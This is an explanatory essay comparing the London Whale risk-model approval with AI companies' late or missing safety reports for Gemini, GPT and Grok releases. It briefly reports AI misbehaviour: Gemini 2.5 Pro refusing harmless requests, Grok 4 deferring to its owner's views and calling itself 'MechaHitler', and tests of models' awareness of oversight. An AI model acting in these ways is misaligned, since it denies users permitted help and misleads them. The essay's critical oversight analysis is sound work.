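In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model even though its users still had to replace an error-prone manual process. The users did not replace it, and the bank relied on the model until the spring. During that time, traders expanded the positions that led to a loss of about $6.2 billion. The case is often called the "London Whale", after the nickname of a trader whose bets were large enough to move the market.

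Two long investigations examined what happened. JPMorgan's own management task force reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March, drawing on the bank's emails and recorded calls. The task force's report should be read with some caution. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the one Dimon had already reached. A bank judging itself may also prefer to emphasize a faulty spreadsheet over a failure to stop a losing trade, because the spreadsheet reflects less badly on its leaders. But the task force's account of the approval embarrasses the bank's own control staff, and the Senate report agrees with it on the main points.

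### How a new model ended a limit breach

The trades belonged to the chief investment office, the unit that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts.

JPMorgan limited the office's *value-at-risk*, or VaR, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed in a given period. The bank used a one-day figure at 95 per cent, so a VaR of $67 million meant the office could expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. The loss on such a day could be many times larger, although press reports at the time called VaR the maximum possible daily loss.

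In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and, from 16 to 19 January, pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer responded by raising the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. This exception had named approvers and an expiry date. The message asking Dimon to agree also said that a new model was close to approval and should cut the office's VaR by about 44 per cent, to $57 million.

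The office had sent that model to the bank's Model Review Group, its validators, in November 2011. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before, had asked for more support than the bank provided, and reported to a trader responsible for the portfolio. On 23 January, the trader emailed the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the task force report, as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have become more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

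The reviewers authorised the model on 30 January, and the office applied it to its positions as of 27 January. The calculated VaR of those positions fell from $132 million under the old model to $66 million under the new one. The breach ended one day before the temporary limit was due to expire, without the office having to sell anything. Formal approval followed on 1 February.

The office believed that the old model overstated its risk, and a bank should replace such a model, so the lower figure is not in itself a sign of manipulation. But the timing gave the reviewers a reason for extra care, because the unit that had proposed the new measure was over its risk limit. Forensic Legibility, a website that analyses such cases, treats this conflict of interest as the central failure. That goes a little too far, since the people who use a model often know its subject best and often propose improvements.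 Independent validators exist partly to deal with that conflict, but the traders were able to hurry them.

### What the approval required

The reviewers had little evidence of how the model performed. They back-tested it on only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The developer told them the office lacked the data for a longer test, because each day's calculation needed records for the previous 264 trading days. Neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk staff objected.

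The 2011 guidance, then less than a year old, called for compensating controls when data were missing. JPMorgan could have kept applying its limit to the old model's figure until the new model had a longer record. Instead, it applied the same limit to the new model's lower figure.

The reviewers noticed that staff calculated the VaR by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, a process they described as "error prone" and difficult to scale. Their approval therefore included an action plan for the office to upgrade its systems and automate the calculation at the same time as the model was approved. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this so quickly.

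The model relied on a set of pricing tools that its developer had built. The approval also specified the statistical method these tools should use to estimate some of the inputs, but they used a different one by default.

| Condition | Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The higher bank-wide limit ends on 31 January | Dimon and the chief risk officer, who had approved it | The new model brought reported VaR below the old limit before that date |
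| The office automates the calculation on approval | The Model Review Group and the office's risk staff | Neither followed up, and staff went on copying data by hand |
| The pricing tools use the approved method | The same two groups | The tools used a different method, which staff found only after the model was in use |

The bank met the first condition on paper, but the risk that condition was supposed to contain remained. By the end of the month, the office had to reduce its positions, obtain another increase in its risk limit or change how it measured risk, and the last option was the easiest for the traders.

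The automation condition failed in a different way. The work was due on the day of approval, so the office had already missed the deadline when it started using the model. No one had to certify that the work was complete before the first official VaR figure came out. The office could keep using the model despite missing the deadline, so it lost nothing by leaving the work undone. The reviewers had finished their main task once they signed the approval, and the task force found no sign that they or the office's risk staff went back to check.

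The third breach was minor because the wrong method had no significant effect on VaR. But finding it led a reviewer to look more closely at the rest of the calculation.

### The spreadsheet error

That closer look uncovered a more serious mistake. To measure how much prices varied, the spreadsheet took the change from an old rate to a new one and divided it by the sum of the two rates. The developer had intended to divide by their average.

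Suppose a rate rose from 98 to 102. Dividing the change of 4 by the average of 100 gives the correct result, 4 per cent. The spreadsheet would divide by the sum, 200, and give 2 per cent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula would halve every movement. When the prices in a portfolio appear to move half as much, the portfolio also appears about half as risky.

This formula error may not fully explain why reported VaR halved in January. The task force judged that the error probably halved measured volatility and lowered VaR, but could not establish how much it lowered VaR. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet, and other parts of the calculation would have offset some of the effect. The new model was also meant to produce lower figures than the old one, even without mistakes.

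The price data was also weak, because some of the contracts traded so rarely that the model received the same price for several days in a row. The model calculated a low risk from these unchanging prices, when they often meant that nobody was trading. Automating the spreadsheets would not have fixed this, and it might not have fixed the formula either, because a programmer could have copied the wrong formula into the new system. But it would have removed the errors from manual copying, and rebuilding the calculation would have given someone a reason to read it line by line. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes spreadsheet errors as very common, since users can mistype data or formulas and add new errors each time a file passes between them.

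JPMorgan returned to the old model in time for its quarterly report of 10 May, when it also disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March. It restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012). Dimon called the new model "inadequate". Because the bank dropped the model instead of correcting it, the difference between the two figures reflects both the spreadsheet error and the intended change of method.

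Investors had seen the lower figure in April without being told that the model had changed. The bank later defended this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*, the bank argued that the January switch was an "interim change" that it had reversed before the May filing. By that reasoning, a company could use a flawed model for a whole quarter without having to explain it, as long as it withdrew the model before the next full report.

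Supervisors also missed the problem. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, for not questioning a new model that made the portfolio look so much safer. In January 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve each imposed a consent order, a binding agreement to correct failings, and JPMorgan Chase told investors that it was already making many of the required changes. By April 2013, the bank had adopted at least its fourth VaR model for these trades since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

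### How much of the loss the model caused

The direct cause of JPMorgan's loss was its traders' positions rather than the VaR model. The positions were enormous, they fell in value, and the traders could not sell them without driving prices further against themselves.

The portfolio had begun as protection against a weak economy. When the bank wanted to reduce it, the office added new trades meant to offset the old ones instead of selling the old ones. The two sets of trades did not match exactly, so changes in their values might not cancel out. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* attributes the loss to this "hedge on a hedge". According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

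JPMorgan's positions were so large that few other traders could take them over. An analyst cited in Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle* put them at nearly 10 per cent of the global market and compared the bank with Amaranth, a hedge fund that lost $6 billion in September 2006 after its model badly underestimated the cost of exiting its positions. Even Thomas Philippon, a finance professor who had identified weaknesses in VaR, was not ready to blame it for JPMorgan's loss.

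The figures partly support him. The restated VaR of $129 million was about a fiftieth of the eventual $6.2 billion loss. On 10 April, after newspapers had reported on the trades, the office estimated that it had lost $400 million in a single day, about three times the old model's average VaR for the previous quarter. Some of that loss had probably built up earlier, because the traders had been understating their losses. Still, even a correct version of either model would not have predicted the eventual loss.

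Other warnings failed to stop the traders. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. In early March, one measure estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, but the office's senior market-risk officer dismissed the result as "garbage". Managers who ignored these warnings might well have ignored a VaR breach too, or raised the limit again as they had in January. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges failings that were more human than technical, describing the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter as poor.

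Still, the new model removed a warning that had already reached the chief executive. Under the old model, the office's average VaR for the quarter was $34 million above its limit. Each further breach would have required managers to either raise the limit openly or make the traders cut their positions, and Dimon would have had to consider the portfolio again in February. The new model made that choice appear unnecessary. It is fair to blame the approval for a lost opportunity to intervene, but not for any particular share of the $6.2 billion loss.

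On the traders' own figures, the portfolio had lost about $169 million by the end of February, less than 3 per cent of the final total. If the reviewers had given the office until 15 February to automate the calculation, and had arranged for the old model to return automatically if the office missed that deadline, the VaR breach would have reappeared before the heavy losses of March. Managers could still have let the traders continue, but they would have known about the breach when they did.

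Such a rule would also have needed protection from the traders. The trader who pressed for approval in January had as much reason to press for an extension in February, and the reviewers had already shown that pressure could affect their work. A condition protects a bank only if the bank stops using the model when the condition is missed, and the people who want to keep using the model should not be able to decide whether that happens.

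## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4: safety reports published late or not at all

The faults in JPMorgan's approval became public because investigators could read the bank's emails. Outsiders judging an AI release usually have only the system card. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released four notable systems without publishing one on launch day.

### How Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro

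Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and reported that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". Google published the first model card 22 days after the release and was still disclosing basic facts about its testing at the end of August.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
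|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Announcement without safety information |
| 2 April | 8 | Statement that some testing came before release and that a card was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Six-page card without dangerous-capability results |
| 28 April | 34 | Revised card mentioning outside testers, but not their names |
| 9 May | 45 | Revised card with dangerous-capability results |
| By 26 June | 93 at most | Technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models |
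| 29 August | 157 | Statement naming the UK AI Security Institute as a tester |

The April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mostly covered how the company had built the model and how it compared with rivals in mathematics, science and programming. The safety results came from automated checks of whether the model followed ordinary content rules. For example, it broke the rules for text answers 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said the main safety limitations were a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a sometimes "preachy" tone. It listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the work it had done, but gave no results and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

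The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had not reached any of the framework's Critical Capability Levels. The model could give accurate, detailed technical information relevant to biological weapons, but did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. In a set of hacking exercises, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It also reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber-attack levels. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

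Google may have published these results earlier, in the 28 April revision of the card. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, reports that this revision mentioned "third party external testers". That phrase appears in the May card's section on dangerous capabilities, so the section probably dates from April. The public had used the model for between 34 and 45 days before learning that it had set off a cyber alert.

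The May card also changed some earlier figures for the same version of the model. The improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 to 7.0 percentage points on text and fell from 4.2 to 0.8 on images. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that the new figures were not comparable with earlier cards. Such changes are normal, but as a result, a report written weeks after release may not contain the numbers that managers had when they approved the release.

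The technical report was available by 26 June, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it. Google had already released a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May.

### The charge of broken promises and the "experimental" label

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than existing models. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an apparent violation of this pledge and later ones, including the Seoul commitments.

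Google called the accusation "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The company argued that the model was still a preview and said a detailed report would follow when the final version became fully available. It said it would publish such a report "once per model family".

Google used the labels inconsistently, calling the March version "Experimental" at launch, "Preview" in the April card and "Experimental" again in the May card. Many people could use the model despite these labels. It soon led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By mid-April, Google was making the model widely available to American college students, although it still limited some uses.

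A preview can work as a compensating control if it restricts who uses the model while staff finish their checks. For example, on 28 October 2026 Google gave only selected cybersecurity defenders access to a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, while it gathered feedback and adjusted the model's guardrails, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. General release came 13 days later. By contrast, the label on Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly affected when Google thought it had to publish a report. A model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get one. Google lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and states in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

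The critics had a stronger case about the contents of the first model card than about its date. The White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, had no deadline, so Google could argue that a report three weeks after release was still on time. But the pledge covered dangerous-capability tests, and the April card left those results out. Google denied departing from any promise, did not treat the release as an exception, and set no date for publishing the missing results.

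### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

| System | Release | First safety report | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The model was a preview |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No date | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None; xAI did not answer questions |

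Nolan and Kahn cite the system card for deep research, OpenAI's tool that searches the web and writes reports, as evidence that Google was not the only company to publish late. OpenAI's delay was almost the same as Google's but attracted less attention.

OpenAI decided that it did not have to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Its reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and it published a safety report for o3 the same week GPT-4.1 was released. If the stronger model was safe enough to release, the weaker one probably was too, though a model can trail on many benchmarks and still be better at something dangerous. OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety results were public. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below. Whether OpenAI broke its commitments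 or GPT-4.1 fell outside them depends on the meaning of "frontier", which OpenAI decided for itself.

xAI gave no reason for the missing Grok 4 card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, denied that it had done no safety testing and said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. He gave no results. Soon after launch, people noticed that Grok 4 looked up the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some political questions. xAI also found that, when asked for its surname, the model searched the web and repeated a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The company changed the model's instructions.

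Tests for help with weapons or hacking would probably not have caught either fault, so neither is evidence against Hendrycks's claim. But without a card, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had looked for this kind of behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, covers malicious use and loss of control. It took almost twice as long to appear as Google's first card, though the gap is smaller when measured against Google's dangerous-capability results.

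### Whether only the publication was late

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin April model card suggested that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but been unwilling to publish the results until every user had access.

Some of the record supports Google. The company wrote in the April card that a range of evaluations took place "prior to release", and included the Frontier Safety Framework tests in the list that followed. An internal council reviewed test results and made the release decision.

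Other details suggest that the review may not have been finished at release. Google's statement of 2 April mentioned only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. The April card lists these separately from the Frontier Safety Framework tests, which are the ones that cover weapons and cyber-attacks. In the May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" from the sentence about its evaluations and gave no dates for the framework tests. It said instead that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google would have needed that argument less if it had complete results for Gemini 2.5 when it released the model.

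The changes in wording may have been routine editing. Even if Google ran some of the tests after release, it may not have broken its own framework, which it described as requiring tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. The public record fits either of Bankston's explanations. The reassuring results do not show which is correct, because any tests staff ran in April could not have informed their decision in March.

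Dated results for a named checkpoint, compared with the date of the council's approval, would have shown whether testing came first. After British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, the company named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes Google describing the institute's checks as part of its development process. That makes testing before release more likely, but Google's statement included no dates or findings.

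A full report takes time to write, and staff may need to remove details that would help an attacker, but neither is a reason to withhold a short summary. On 25 March, Google could have published one page listing the finished tests and any alert thresholds the model had reached. A discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog of Google's later Gemini 3 report includes a similar proposal for outside testers. They could confirm on release day the basic facts and that they had no overwhelming objection, then publish more careful reports later.

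Until a safety report is published, outsiders have to make decisions without its information. A software company deciding in April 2025 whether to let Gemini 2.5 Pro work inside its network would have wanted to know about the cyber alert. It might have used the model anyway, since Google found that the model had not reached the critical level, but it could have added its own monitoring.

### Publication dates up to late 2026

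Google has published its safety reports more promptly since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list, gives the date of each card's latest version. The date for Gemini 3 Pro is 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month.

Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available and published its model card on 13 October 2026, the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on Google's blog. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent testing for biological and cyber risks, the robustness of safeguards, and the possibility of people losing control of the model. The 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had nothing comparable at launch.

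Critics faulted Gemini 3.5 in 2026 for lacking such a report, but its case is more complicated. The newsletter writer handyai complained in *Model Drop* that Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash without a safety card. Google's list shows that the card was last revised on 19 May 2026, so it must have existed by the day Google unveiled the model at its annual developer conference. The writer may have looked before the card went online.

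The complaint is fairer if it concerns depth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the cards of older models for much of its content. Its conclusion about severe risks rests mainly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google ran extra cyber tests on the new model and found it below the critical level. The list still gave the May date in November, so Google had not expanded the card since. A more capable Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). It does not appear on the list, but a report is missing only if Google released the model.

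The quality of reporting varies much more between companies. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded companies on evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
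| xAI | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |

These grades measure what companies test and disclose, not whether they publish on release day. xAI now reports on weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation, as in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026). The index still faults xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can automate AI research, and for having no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it would not violate one by releasing a model without a report.

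Publishing safety reports on time matters more as releases come closer together. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If Google had taken 45 days to publish Argon's dangerous-capability results, as it may have done for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would have appeared on 27 November, when Carbon and Neon were already on general release. Google's list doesn't show whether those two models had cards at general release, because its newest entry is from 5 November, five days before Carbon's general release.

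## Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro: releases covered by another system's tests

A company can publish a safety report on time and still leave out one of the systems it releases. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI each offered a slower, more expensive way of running a model and at first pointed to tests of a related system. Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's "Pro" versions both use extra computing power on each question to get a better answer. Whether such a system needs its own tests depends on how much the extra computing adds to the model's capabilities, and on whether the underlying model is the one the company tested.

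### The Deep Think upgrade of 12 February 2026

Google reported in its 12 February announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, that the upgraded mode had scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unstated rule. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the upgrade that day, and Google gave selected researchers, engineers and businesses access through its API. The announcement does not mention safety tests or a new underlying model.

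Google promised evaluations in its safety framework when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any for Deep Think. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further safety tests, and that these showed the model was fit for release.

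Both answers could be true, but they justify the release differently. If the old tests were enough, Google didn't need new ones. If they weren't, and Google had run new ones, it could have said what those covered. Google had documented Deep Think separately before, in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 1 August 2025).

### Which model ran that week

On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that people therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

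Google's later statements make the inference very likely. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) reports Google as saying that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had debuted in Deep Think the week before. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, attributes the 84.6 per cent score to "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026" and says the mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The page's programming and physics scores also match those in the 12 February announcement.

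The size of the improvement also fits this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1 per cent on the puzzles without Deep Think, so the mode would have needed to add only 7.5 percentage points. If it had been running on Gemini 3 Pro, it would have needed to add 53.5.

Whether the weights were identical is less certain. Google may have used an earlier checkpoint of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12 February and trained it further before the 19th. The spokesperson may also have been speaking loosely, since Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But being based on an older model was not enough reason to rely on that model's tests, and Google did not rely on them for long.

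### What the Gemini 3.1 Pro card adds

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company ran a full evaluation of the new model "focusing on Deep Think mode".

| Risk | Mode tested | Main result | Alert threshold reached? | Critical level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Deep Think | Accurate, usable information, but incomplete instructions for critical stages | No | No |
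| Cyber-attacks | Both | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Deep Think | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief, compared with a non-AI baseline; same as Gemini 3 Pro | No | No |
| Automating AI research | Deep Think | 1.27 on RE-Bench, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro | No | No |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Deep Think | Almost 100 per cent on three tests that no other model had solved consistently | No | No |

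RE-Bench is a set of engineering tasks from AI research, on which a score of 1 matches a human reference solution. On one task, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The three misalignment tests measure how well a model understands its own situation, including how often someone checks its work. The model performed less consistently on the others.

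These results are reassuring about the system subscribers had been using, provided it was the same one. They do not show that Google had the evidence in time, because the card gives their date only as February 2026. A full evaluation across five kinds of risk probably takes more than a week, so some of the work likely started before the 12th, which would fit the spokesperson's second answer. If Google had finished by then, it published good evidence a week late and gave the Midas Project a poor reason for not having published it. If it had not finished, people used the system before Google knew whether it had reached a critical level. That would look much more like a breach, since Google never acknowledged an exception.

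Relying on the older tests made least sense for cyber-attacks. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide a "safety buffer" only while models stay below them. Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded the cyber-attack threshold, so its results gave no assurance about a more capable successor. Google cites this as its reason for running extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In those extra tests, the model unexpectedly did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, after allowing for the cost of the additional computing. Even when Google let it use a great deal of computing, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. Testing only Deep Think could therefore have led Google to underestimate the model, even though testing only the more powerful mode would normally be the cautious choice.

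### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. As its title indicates, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the first of them. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that the better system had no published safety tests. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".)

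Critics argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research and organising cyber-attacks. It scored 58.7 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4 per cent, although the three companies may have provided different tools. None of these scores measures danger directly. The critics objected that OpenAI had published measurements of how useful Pro was, but none of how dangerous it might be.

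The critics found the problem by accident. While preparing a different study, they spent $6,000 running biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, but when they looked for OpenAI's safety results for Pro to compare with theirs, they found none. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. The critics' best guess was that it outperformed all other models on some biology tasks for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

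Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would block dangerous requests. They were more worried that researchers would underestimate what the best available systems could do. They conceded that OpenAI might have tested Pro without publishing the results, but said they would bet "significant money" that any such tests were less thorough than those for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

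The critics later added a prominent correction to their post. A reader had pointed out that OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro, in June 2025, and other people had already complained about it. The reader thought a Pro version was the same model with extra software that runs it several times and selects the best answer. The critics accepted that this was probably right and said they should have looked harder into what Pro was. The post's title is therefore misleading, because OpenAI had tested the model but apparently not the product built on it.

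They still stood by their recommendations, because OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it as a separate model for programmers, and because a person planning an attack would use the whole product. They proposed that a team of one to three people outside the companies run a standard set of existing tests whenever a major model comes out without a substantial system card.

OpenAI's documents support the reader's account. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes the Pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary thinking model with "parallel test time compute", meaning it works on several attempts at once. OpenAI later described GPT-5.5 Pro in the same way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that o3-pro was the same model as o3 but thought for longer. GPT-5.4 Pro probably followed the same pattern, so it does not raise the suspicion, as Deep Think does, that a new model was released under an old model's name.

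### Does a safe model make a safe system?

The reader also suggested why OpenAI might see no need for separate tests. If a model is safe to release even when someone builds malicious software around it, then it must be safe with OpenAI's own software around it. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The Pro version has the same weights as a model that OpenAI has tested.
2. The tests establish that this model is safe however people use it, including when they run it many times and keep the best answer.
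3. The model's safeguards work equally well in the Pro version.
4. The Pro version is therefore safe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and there is good evidence that the weights are the same. That a model is safe under *any* use is much harder to establish, because tests measure what it does with a certain amount of computing and number of attempts, and more of either can produce a better result.

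Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will succeed about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A system that makes eight attempts and can recognise the correct solution would therefore score about 83 per cent with the same weights. If a company treated 50 per cent as a warning sign, a test with one attempt per problem would give a score of 20 per cent and raise no warning.

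In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems and may not recognise its best answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of single attempts at expert-level hacking tasks. With five attempts at each task, it solved 90.5 per cent of them at least once. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 99.6 per cent.

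Even for GPT-5, OpenAI did not fully rely on the ordinary model's tests to cover the Pro version. It generally considered the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat the tests, according to a passage of the GPT-5 card quoted in the discussion of *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. But it did test the Pro version on biology, explaining that the ordinary model was already near the High threshold and that parallel computing "can further increase performance on some evaluations". OpenAI thus accepted that a Pro version might cross a threshold that the underlying model had not.

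It is easier to defend a narrower argument, that a company can skip separate tests if the extra computing adds too little capability to carry the system over the next threshold. The company would need a rough estimate of how much capability it adds, and the available results vary widely.

| Test | Without the extra computing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |
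| Biochemistry, GPT-5.5 | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| Practical knowledge for biological threats, GPT-5.5 | Below 80% | 81.7% |
| Google's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached | No greater ability |

The biology results suggest that a Pro version is worth testing separately, although the GPT-5.2 scores in AiNews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* would suggest that it hardly is. In biochemistry, switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro raised the score about five times as much as switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the test of practical knowledge, OpenAI found that, leaving refusals aside, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 per cent and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it. The margin was equal to one question in a 60-question test, but OpenAI had allowed for such a crossing with GPT-5.

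Extra computing may still help an attacker, despite Google's cyber result. The UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 kept improving on hacking tasks as testers let it produce more text, right up to the limits they had set. Deep Think's approach may suit those tasks less well than letting the model work longer on one attempt.

The effect of a higher score also depends on which safeguards are already in place. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that o3 was below the High threshold in all three categories the company tracks. If o3-pro had crossed one of those thresholds, OpenAI's framework would have required strong safeguards that it had not required for o3. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a Pro version would have needed a higher category of protection in those areas only if it reached the Critical threshold. The missing tests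 were therefore potentially more serious for o3-pro, although GPT-5.4 Pro was far more capable.

The premise about safeguards is more plausible than the one about testing. A filter that checks the final answer can work the same way no matter how many drafts the system wrote first. But if a harmful request gets past the filter, a stronger system may give a more useful answer, so the same failure rate can do more damage.

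As the reader observed, customers could also build something like Pro by asking the ordinary model a question many times and having a model choose the best response. They could not copy OpenAI's method exactly because the company hides the model's full reasoning. A determined attacker could therefore get some of Pro's abilities even if OpenAI withheld it. This is a good reason to test the ordinary model with many attempts before releasing it, but it does not justify leaving the stronger set-up untested.

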